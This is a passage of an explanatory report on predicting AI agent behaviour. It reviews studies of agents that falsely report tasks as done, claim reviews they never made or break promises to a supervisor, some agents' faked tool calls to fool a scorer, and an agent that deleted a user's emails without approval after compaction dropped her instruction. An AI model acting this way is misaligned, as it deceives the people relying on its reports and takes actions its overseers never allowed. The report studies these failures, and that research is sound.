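| Repairs to the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Someone who forecasts an agent's behavior from its goal expects it to notice when something is wrong and keep trying to fix it. The agents that repaired the wrong problem did this. The forecast failed because they misdiagnosed the problem, and persisting only made their runs longer. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so an agent that has been fixing something for a long time is probably fixing the wrong thing.

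Recognising an error from the record is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues asked a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had gone wrong. Giving it the task's main requirements as well as its name raised the share it caught to 28.8%. For runs that had failed by neglecting a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%.

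The separate model hadn't written any of the text it was reading, so it had no mistakes of its own to imitate and no plan of its own to stick to, yet it still missed most of the failures. Some of what looks like an agent's unwillingness to correct itself is therefore probably an inability to see the error, and telling the agent to try harder would do little to fix that. The models in these runs date mostly from 2025, and their successors may make fewer errors and notice more of them. A forecaster would need to measure the error rate and the detection rate separately, because one can improve without the other.

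## Why do agents report success when the task is not done?

Suppose the booking agent's final message is "Your room is booked for Thursday at two. I checked the calendar to make sure." The first sentence is a false success if the manager finds no booking on the calendar, and the second is an overclaim if the trajectory shows that the agent never opened the calendar.

An agent can overclaim without reporting a false success, and it can report a false success without overclaiming. If it books the room but says it checked a calendar it never opened, it has overclaimed about a task that succeeded. If the site displays a confirmation and then loses the booking, an agent that passes on the confirmation has reported a false success, even though its trajectory supports everything it wrote. The evidence against an overclaim is in the agent's own record, but the agent may lack the information that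 would reveal a false success.

Someone predicting from the goal would expect few of either. An assistant who wants the manager to have a room on Thursday has good reason to admit that there isn't one, because the manager could then look elsewhere.

### False success in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. At the end of each run, a program checks whether the company's system is in the state it should be in. Agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed 1,730 of these runs.

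Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully", "has been processed" or "you're all set" marked a false success. "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Company | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
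| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. The agents usually succeeded, so the 616 false successes make up only about 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a confident claim of success, about 7% of those claims were false.

A person who read 200 of the failed trajectories agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the phrase search doesn't check whether the agent took the action it mentioned. An agent that refunded the wrong amount and wrote "your refund has been processed" counts as a false success. It failed the task, but it may have described its action accurately.

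The share of failures in which the agent reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before it acts. When the Qwen model falsely reported success, it tended to reason that its action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Expecting this model to check more because it reasons more would therefore have been a mistake.

In the telephone company's runs, the customer could check independently whether the problem was solved. Advani suggests that this may have suppressed false success, but treats it as an observation, since only one of the three companies worked this way and it produced just 15 cases. The check could have had this effect in at least two ways. The agent may make fewer false claims when someone can catch them, or the customer may tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work, which puts the failure in the agent's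 input. A goal-level forecaster could easily have anticipated the second effect.

### A status that is always "success"

Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands across simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it records a status of "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check whether it did the errand. Because the agent's claim is recorded as a status, nobody has to interpret its closing message.

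The published results cover 8,190 runs with four models, the newest of them GPT-4o, and four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Recorded "success" | Recorded "fail" | Recorded nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

Advani's main figure, that 75.8% of failures were false successes, comes from a selected group of 1,879 failed runs, of which 1,425 had recorded "success". It excludes the first two scaffolds, because their status never varied and so was not a self-assessment. It also excludes every run that recorded nothing, because those agents stopped partway without claiming anything.

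Including the first two scaffolds would raise the figure, because every failed run with a status in them was a false success. Including the silent runs would lower it. For the last two scaffolds, counting silent runs as failures reduces the share from 76% to about 49%. The chance that a reported success was false is a separate measure. It was 71% in those two scaffolds, where agents recorded "success" 2,014 times and had failed in 1,425 of those runs. A report of success from these older agents was therefore much less reliable than one from the customer-service agents.

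The two excluded scaffolds are an unusually clear case for design-level prediction. They recorded "success" 2,602 times and never recorded "fail", whatever had happened. Someone who had seen the first hundred of those statuses could have predicted the rest without knowing the task, the model or the result. Someone predicting from the agents' goals would have expected at least some agents to notice that they had failed and record it.

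Advani doesn't explain why these scaffolds never recorded a failure. The model may have chosen "success" every time, or the scaffold may have supplied the word, in which case the status would not be evidence about the model's honesty.

### Claiming to have read unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible reviewing jobs. Three involve checking code for security or other faults. In the fourth, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the fifth it reads 519 documents to plan a software team's next few weeks of work. The agent is told to end each job with a one-page brief and to report how it scoped its review.

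The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's input. This test is lenient because an agent can pass it without reading most of the file. They ran twelve models 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

In 67.9% of these runs, the agent failed to touch every file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the report from each incomplete review and judged what it told the user:

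- 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% left the gap unmentioned.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers ran the judging model eight times for each verdict, and it gave the same answer all eight times on 91.1% of the runs. Chance variation therefore explains little of the result, though the judging model could still be consistently wrong.

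In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of a program, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the same program. This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and a reader would probably assume it had read them all.

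Other agents reported honestly that their work was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read line by line only 74 of the 240 proofs it was given, and it named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

Lack of room doesn't explain why agents running on the eight proprietary models skipped files, since even the largest set would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among those models. Smyth and colleagues can't rule out that context limits played a part for the other four models, whose weights are freely available. The researchers designed the jobs to make thorough review demanding, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and will be too high for many everyday tasks.

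### What the false reports concealed

The researchers planted one to four defects in each job, such as code that stored customers' full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

Unread lines, rather than the false claim itself, account for most of the difference in missed defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than those that made the false claim, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

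Smyth and colleagues then tested whether dividing up the work would help. They ran six of the models on another 1,200 reviews. In half of them, the agent had to give part of the work to subagents, which are helper agents that it starts. In the other half, it had to do everything itself.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
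| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents reduced the number of misleading reports because they left fewer reviews incomplete. However, the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews rose. The reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may have differed from those that stayed incomplete without them, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made any agent less honest.

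A main agent that delegates work may also be mistaken rather than misleading when it reports success. For example, a subagent may claim to have read its 40 files when it hasn't, and the main agent may repeat the claim without evidence that it is false. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's document describing a new model's tests and risks), which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

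### Did the agents believe they had finished?

Someone who predicts an agent's behavior from its goals can explain some false reports of success by supposing that the agent sincerely believed it was done. In AppWorld runs that ended in a false report of success, the agent typically looked things up, such as a list of payments, and then declared the errand complete. In runs where the agent admitted failure, it had more often tried repeatedly to change something, such as by placing the same order two or three times. Agents may admit failure mainly when the record of their actions makes it obvious.

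Agents may also miss their own failures, which can be hard to spot even for models that did none of the work. Advani asked five models to judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. Given one false success and one real success, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They also tended to trust false successes more than honest failures, apparently because the false successes were worded confidently.

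Advani got better results from a much simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise words and phrases that tend to accompany false success. It scored about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The program has no model of refunds or the agent's aims, but for this purpose the patterns it learned from earlier runs were more useful than a model's judgment of whether the agent had done its job. The patterns were quite specific, though, and the score fell below 70% when the program was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse.

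Mistaken belief explains the OverclaimBench results less convincingly, because the agent's own record shows which files it opened. Under Dennett's rule, the forecaster should assume that the agent knows this. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had been estimating how much they had read, those that had read more should have made the claim more often.

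Some false reports of success could still be sincere mistakes. An agent might print hundreds of files with one command, receive truncated output and assume it has read them all. The researchers also found a different kind of error when they gave models a single defective proof to approve. The models that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. They may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version they expected.

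Asking the agent directly is another way to test whether it mistakenly believes the task is done. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which often left large tasks unfinished but reported them as done. When he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically replied at once that they hadn't.

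In one case, a user had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said only that the task was done. When the user later asked about the machines, its answer showed that it had detected the errors. In another case, the same user asked an agent to convert a program to a new way of running its functions. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach".

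These are one user's experiences on unusually hard tasks, so they don't show how often this happens. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent had the answer in mind when it wrote its report, because the question may have caused the model to compare the instructions with the record for the first time. But the evidence was evidently in its input, and the model could use it when asked. Someone predicting the agent's behavior from the goals they attributed to it would have expected it to use the evidence without being asked.

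### Did training reward looking finished?

During training, a person, a program or another model scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't fully check the work, a convincing report that the task is done may score as well as doing it.

A small invented model shows when this happens. Say a report that the grader accepts as complete earns 1 point, a report that admits a gap earns a points, and a false claim that the grader catches earns nothing. If the grader catches false claims with probability d, then

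average score for a false claim = 1 − d

A false claim of success scores better than an honest admission whenever 1 − d is greater than a, where d is the chance that the grader catches the false claim and a is the score for an admission. If admissions earn 0.4, the grader has to catch more than 60% of false claims for honesty to score better. Finishing the job earns the full point, minus some amount c for the extra steps and the chance of an error. A false claim scores better than finishing whenever d is less than c, so the incentive to make one is strongest when the work is long, tedious and hard to check.

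According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has blamed graders of this kind for its o3 model's false reports of actions it hadn't taken. OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. No one can tell how much the training helped without an otherwise identical model that lacked it. Training on impossible tasks may also do little to make models report honestly on tasks that are merely tedious.

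*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training can have this kind of effect. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

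Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Only the documents differed between the two copies, so the beliefs they instilled probably caused the gap, which grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed a similar pattern. In one example, the model worked out that the grader would run tests, promised never to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the user.

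Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises and falsified records, not false claims of completion, and they tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released. Their result shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes a grader wants, but it doesn't show that this is why agents in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they hadn't opened.

Greenblatt also suspects poor incentives in training, and calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks training has left the models with a jumble of habits rather than one coherent goal of looking successful. These habits did well with graders, and include skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious.

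Training could also have this effect without ever rewarding a false claim. Smyth and colleagues point out that if tasks in training were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, then "finish the work" and "report the work as finished" would have earned the same scores. A model could have learned the second and behaved perfectly until it was given a longer job. Better checking would help if the graders had been fooled, but if the model never reported unfinished work as done during training, the developer would need to add longer and more tedious tasks.

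One of Advani's results doesn't fit well with the idea that false claims increase as work gets harder. In AppWorld, false successes made up 88.2% of the classified failures on the easiest tasks but 70.1% on the hardest. This may be because an agent that fails an easy task often hasn't noticed any difficulty, whereas hard tasks produce more errors that it can't overlook. The models were also old, and may have had less of the kind of training that Greenblatt blames.

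### Is the closing message just a form?

An agent may also report success because it has learned, or is required, to end a run that way. If most of the closing messages in a model's training examples described finished work, its own will tend to do the same, even when the task is not done.

Some scaffolds go further and require the agent to write particular words before it can stop. To keep Claude Opus 4.5 from finishing early, Greenblatt let it end its run only by writing a sentence along the lines of "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist", and told it to write this only if it was true. The rule helped, but the scaffold checked only for the words, and the agent sometimes wrote them when they were false. Someone who assumed that the agent meant what it wrote would expect the rule to guarantee a finished task.

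OverclaimBench agents also had a blank to fill, because the instructions asked them to describe the scope of their review. The claims they made varied with the software they ran in. Claude models used Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, as did the four models with freely available weights. The others used scaffolds made by their own developers. Pooling the published counts by scaffold gives these shares of the incomplete reviews:

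| Scaffold | Models | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 7 | 433 | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3 | 219 | 48% | 45% | 6% |
| Grok Build (xAI) | 1 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 1 | 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Each of the seven models in Claude Code left the gap unmentioned in at most 23% of its incomplete reviews, while each of the five in other scaffolds did so in at least 30%. The four open models resembled the Claude models in this respect, although other companies made them. The scaffold's instructions may therefore affect whether an agent misleads by an explicit claim or by silence. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody ran the GPT or Grok models in Claude Code, and the open models may have learned a similar style in training.

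These two explanations overlap, because training that rewarded claims of success could have produced the habit of ending with one. But they predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the agent makes false claims because they bring reward, it should make fewer when it expects someone to check. If it is filling in a report out of habit, a warning about checks should matter less than the wording of the request. Replacing "describe the scope of your review" with "list every file you did not open" might then produce far more honest reports. Greenblatt's experience with direct questions fits this second prediction, but he didn't test it systematically. The low rate of false success claims at the telephone company fits the first, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the customer told the agent about the failure.

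### Are the agents scheming?

Some researchers count false reports of success as possible signs of scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. The researchers searched more than 183,420 transcripts shared on X and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. According to the news site Common Dreams, some users had reported agents pretending to have completed tasks.

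The count includes much more than the definition of scheming covers. An incident can qualify as scheming-related if the agent acted against the user's wishes even once without hiding it, or hid something without having a conflicting goal. We therefore can't infer from the 698 incidents how many agents had a secret aim. We also can't estimate how common such incidents are, because people tend to post the most striking transcripts.

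Scheming is a rival explanation for false reports that attributes a hidden goal to the agent in place of the assigned one. Unlike the other explanations, it implies that an agent should keep concealing unfinished work when questioned, at least while it expects to get away with it. Greenblatt found that agents instead disclosed the unfinished work when asked a simple question, and he doesn't regard the behavior as intentional sabotage. The OverclaimBench agents also left an easily checked record of every file they had failed to open, and the researchers had not pressured or instructed them to hide anything.

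Deliberate deception does occur in other settings. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls by agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records. An agent that forges its trajectory could pass the checks that expose overclaims, so those checks are reliable only if the scaffold keeps a record that the agent can't alter.

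## What happens when an instruction drops out of the agent's input?

Suppose the manager tells the booking agent to find a room for Thursday at two and adds, "Show me the room before you confirm it." The agent reads the descriptions of sixty rooms, and the record of the run outgrows the context window. The scaffold replaces the record with a summary that begins "Goal: book a meeting room for Thursday at two" and leaves out the manager's second sentence. The agent follows every instruction still in its input, so it picks a good room and confirms it without showing it to the manager.

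Someone who predicts from what the manager wrote will expect the agent to ask before booking the room, while someone who has read the summary will expect it to book without asking. Both assume a competent agent with a goal, but only the second person knows which goal is still in the model's input.

### How text leaves the input

A scaffold can shorten the record by truncation, which deletes part of it and leaves the rest unchanged. A simple version keeps only the latest messages. Other versions cut messages from the middle, or replace the results of old tool calls with a short placeholder. Anyone who knows the truncation rule can predict which text it will remove.

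Compaction is harder to predict because a model writes the replacement. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does it, and most popular agents work in much the same way:

1. The scaffold compares the length of the record with a threshold somewhat below the context window.
2. Once the record passes the threshold, the scaffold sends all of it to a model with a standard request for a summary.
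3. The model writes the summary.
4. The scaffold puts the summary in place of the record and continues the run.
5. When the record gets too long again, the scaffold repeats the process. This time the model sees the earlier summary and whatever followed it, but not the original text.

The model's input still contains the manager's instruction when it writes the first summary. If the summary omits the instruction, the model's later input doesn't contain it. Suppose the records of two runs differed only in that sentence, and their summaries were identical. From then on, the agent would be equally likely in both runs to confirm the room without asking.

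The instruction can still have an effect if it survives somewhere else, such as in a notes file the agent reopens or in standing instructions the scaffold adds to every call. Most scaffolds also save the full record, but they don't send it to the model. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh summary from the full record for every user message would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per message, using Claude Fable 5 with an 800,000-token record and a 100,000-token summary.

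### What a summary has no room for

The scaffold has to produce the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a game in which Alice reads the record and sends Bob a single message of limited length. Bob then gets a question and must answer it from the message alone. They prove that, for a given error rate, the shortest possible summary is exactly as long as the shortest possible message in the game. Limits already proved for such messages therefore apply to summaries too, whichever model writes them.

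These limits follow from a counting argument. Suppose the record contains n independent yes-or-no facts, and the question may be about any of them. There are 2ⁿ possible records but only 2ᴮ possible summaries of B bits. If B is smaller than n, at least two records must share a summary. Those records differ in at least one fact, and an agent that works only from the summary can't answer correctly about that fact in both cases.

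Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 web addresses, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. They told it in advance that the only questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits, or slightly less than one bit per address. In three trials of 200 questions each, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% wrong, which is no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard compact way of storing a set, would have got about a third wrong at the same size. When the full list stayed in the input, the model got 2% wrong.

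Lack of space doesn't explain the booking agent's mistake, though. "Show me the room before you confirm it" is about ten tokens, and even a short summary has several hundred. The theorem shows that every summary must lose something, but not that it must lose the manager's instruction.

### Missing text and neglected text

An agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its input, as the vending-machine agents did when they derailed before their memory was full. Researchers reported in 2024 that models made poor use of information in the middle of long inputs, and engineers now call the general decline in performance as inputs get longer "context rot". The models tested then are long out of date, but ignored instructions still need a different remedy from missing ones. Restoring a missing instruction may solve the problem, but if the instruction was there all along, a developer would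 have to move it, repeat it or shorten the text around it.

One can tell the two apart by searching the model's input at the step where it broke the instruction. In the test with web addresses, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error rate of only 2% when using a list of about 500,000 tokens, so nearly all the later errors came from deletion. But each of those questions named the address to look for. It may be harder for a model to follow an instruction to ask before confirming, because it has to do so at a step where nobody mentions the instruction.

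### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

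The agent started deleting emails. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshot of the conversation. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she told the agent three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

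Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. This is her own account, not an independent finding, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Confirming it would require the agent's log, which would show what the model's input contained when the deletions began.

When Yue asked the agent about it afterwards, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is consistent with her explanation. Her question had just mentioned the missing approval, so the model could have written the reply whether or not the instruction had been in its input during the deletions.

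Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's later messages. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers told her the software has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If the readers were right, longer messages such as "Stop don't do anything" may not have triggered it.

The agent was still acting purposefully. It searched the inbox, referred to a list of emails to keep, and wrote a command to trash everything else from before 15 February. One of its notes reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If Yue's account is correct, the agent was pursuing the goal it still had, and someone who had seen the summary might have predicted this. The failed prediction depended on the agent still working from Yue's instruction.

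The weeks of successful trials gave little warning. The request was much the same in both inboxes, so someone predicting from the agent's goal had no reason to expect a difference. Someone predicting from its design would have asked whether the test inbox was big enough to trigger compaction.

### Repeating the accident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with freely available weights. They asked the agent to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. The emails contained about 157,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the record once it passed 100,000. At roughly 340 tokens per email, a trial with fewer than about 290 emails would not have triggered compaction, and so would not have revealed the problem.

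The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the point of compaction. They then continued each run five times from its summary, each time with a different phrase such as "Keep going." None of the phrases gave permission to delete anything.

| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

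The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, even though the prompt used to request it, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for the user's constraints. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions shared just 20 summaries.

The overall risk combines how often the instruction disappears with how often the agent then does what it forbade:

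P(violation) = P(lost) × P(violation if lost) + P(kept) × P(violation if kept)

The overall chance of deletions here is 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 30%. Even a forecaster who knew the instruction was gone should not have been sure of deletions, since the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without it. The text that replaced the instruction in the summary probably mattered too. In one example, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

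In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails despite the repeated instruction, the instruction was in its input, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation. One agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

### How often do summaries keep instructions?

Wang and colleagues call an instruction of this kind a side constraint. It governs how the agent carries out a task, continues to apply, and can be removed without changing the main goal. They wrote 15 of them, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric measurements, and added each one to the first user message in 50 long records of tool use, 50 of online research and 50 of ordinary chat. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether the constraint was still present after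 compaction. A person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them.

The table gives the share of constraints that survived. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are two standard summary requests, and OpenClaw uses Pi.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
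| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that 17% of constraints survive on average, is of little use to a forecaster because it covers methods that kept almost nothing and one that kept 98% of the constraints in research records. GPT-5.4-mini's results also aren't directly comparable with the other models' because it worked with longer records, about 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

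The chat records are a harsh test because each 100,000-token record joins about 128 separate conversations, and even a careful person might assume that an instruction from the first one no longer applied. The research records of that length don't have this problem, because each came from a single task.

Instructions survived more often when they were recent or the record was short. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi request, 36% of instructions in the tool-use records survived when they came in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. In tool-use records of 10,000 tokens, the best retention was around 90%. Labelling a constraint as important helped somewhat. Repeating it also helped somewhat, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

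Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. But when the researchers asked a model to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant action after compaction, it chose the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time. It did so 80% of the time even with the method that kept the fewest constraints, 0.8%. In many cases the compliant action may have been the sensible one anyway, or the work already done may have reflected the constraint. The 28.6% figure therefore measures how many constraints stayed in the text, and is a poor guide to how many an agent would break.

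### Does putting the instruction back restore compliance?

If missing text causes the failure, restoring it should fix the failure without changing the model, the goal or the summary. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrives and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. After compaction, the scaffold adds the list to the end of the summary.

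The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. Compliance in the two-choice questions rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%, about the same as when the researchers added the exact constraint by hand. Explicitly asking for a summary that preserved the user's constraints worked less well. It raised retention in the chat records from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

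This is strong evidence that the agents could follow the instructions and failed because they no longer had them. However, the separate list also moves the instruction from the distant past to the end of the input. A further test helps to separate these effects. Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools, to requests that involved six of the constraints:

| What the model's input contained | Compliant responses |
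|---|---|
| Full record, instruction never given | 28% |
| Full record, with the instruction | 73% |
| Summary of the record with the instruction | 32% |
| Summary, with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

The percentages exclude responses that were too unclear to judge. After compaction, the model complied little more often than if the user had never given the instruction. But the model also disobeyed the instruction in about a quarter of its responses when the full record still contained it. In the two-choice version, which covered all 15 constraints, compliance with the full record was only 59% to 71%. The separate list therefore corrects for the model ignoring instructions that are still in the record, as well as for compaction deleting them.

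Each of these tests also consists of a single request made right after the model receives the instruction. The 13 sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment suggest that a restored instruction may work less reliably when the agent has to take many more steps.

### What agents can recover from their files

Compaction often does little harm to performance on the task itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small language models. They set compaction to begin at thresholds ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run, but its scores and those of Claude Opus 4.6 did not change noticeably. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers, however, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at that threshold.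 The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, and the results for training models were too variable to support a conclusion.

Salle and colleagues explain this by whether the agents could reread what they had forgotten. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can open its files, but those files don't contain the user's ban on internet access. In the program-building task, the first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary instructions called for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

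Part of that increase may come from which models reached a tenth compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted the fewest rules, 0.51 per summary compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and compacted less often than the GPT models. But repeated compaction can also increase omissions by itself, because once a rule is missing from one summary, the next has no source to restore it from.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them, far more than in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, though the models, scaffolds and instructions were all different. Descriptions of what to build disappeared 6.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% for limits on what to change. A second judging model detected more losses overall but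 the same broad pattern.

This helps explain why a goal-level forecast can go wrong even when an agent seems to be doing well. The goal usually stays in the input, so the agent continues to make visible progress. The conditions the user attached to the goal are more likely to drop out, and a test that scores only the finished product may not detect their loss.

### Do agents break the rules that summaries omit?

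Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke the missing rules. For the program-building task, each case in the table below is one rule during the stretch of work after one compaction. For the real sessions, the table covers only constraints that became relevant again.

| Setting | Broken when the summary omitted the rule | Broken when the summary kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Building programs | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
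| Real coding sessions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Agents broke missing rules more often in both settings, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In 10 of its 12 runs with violations, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before the first compaction, while the rules were still in its input.

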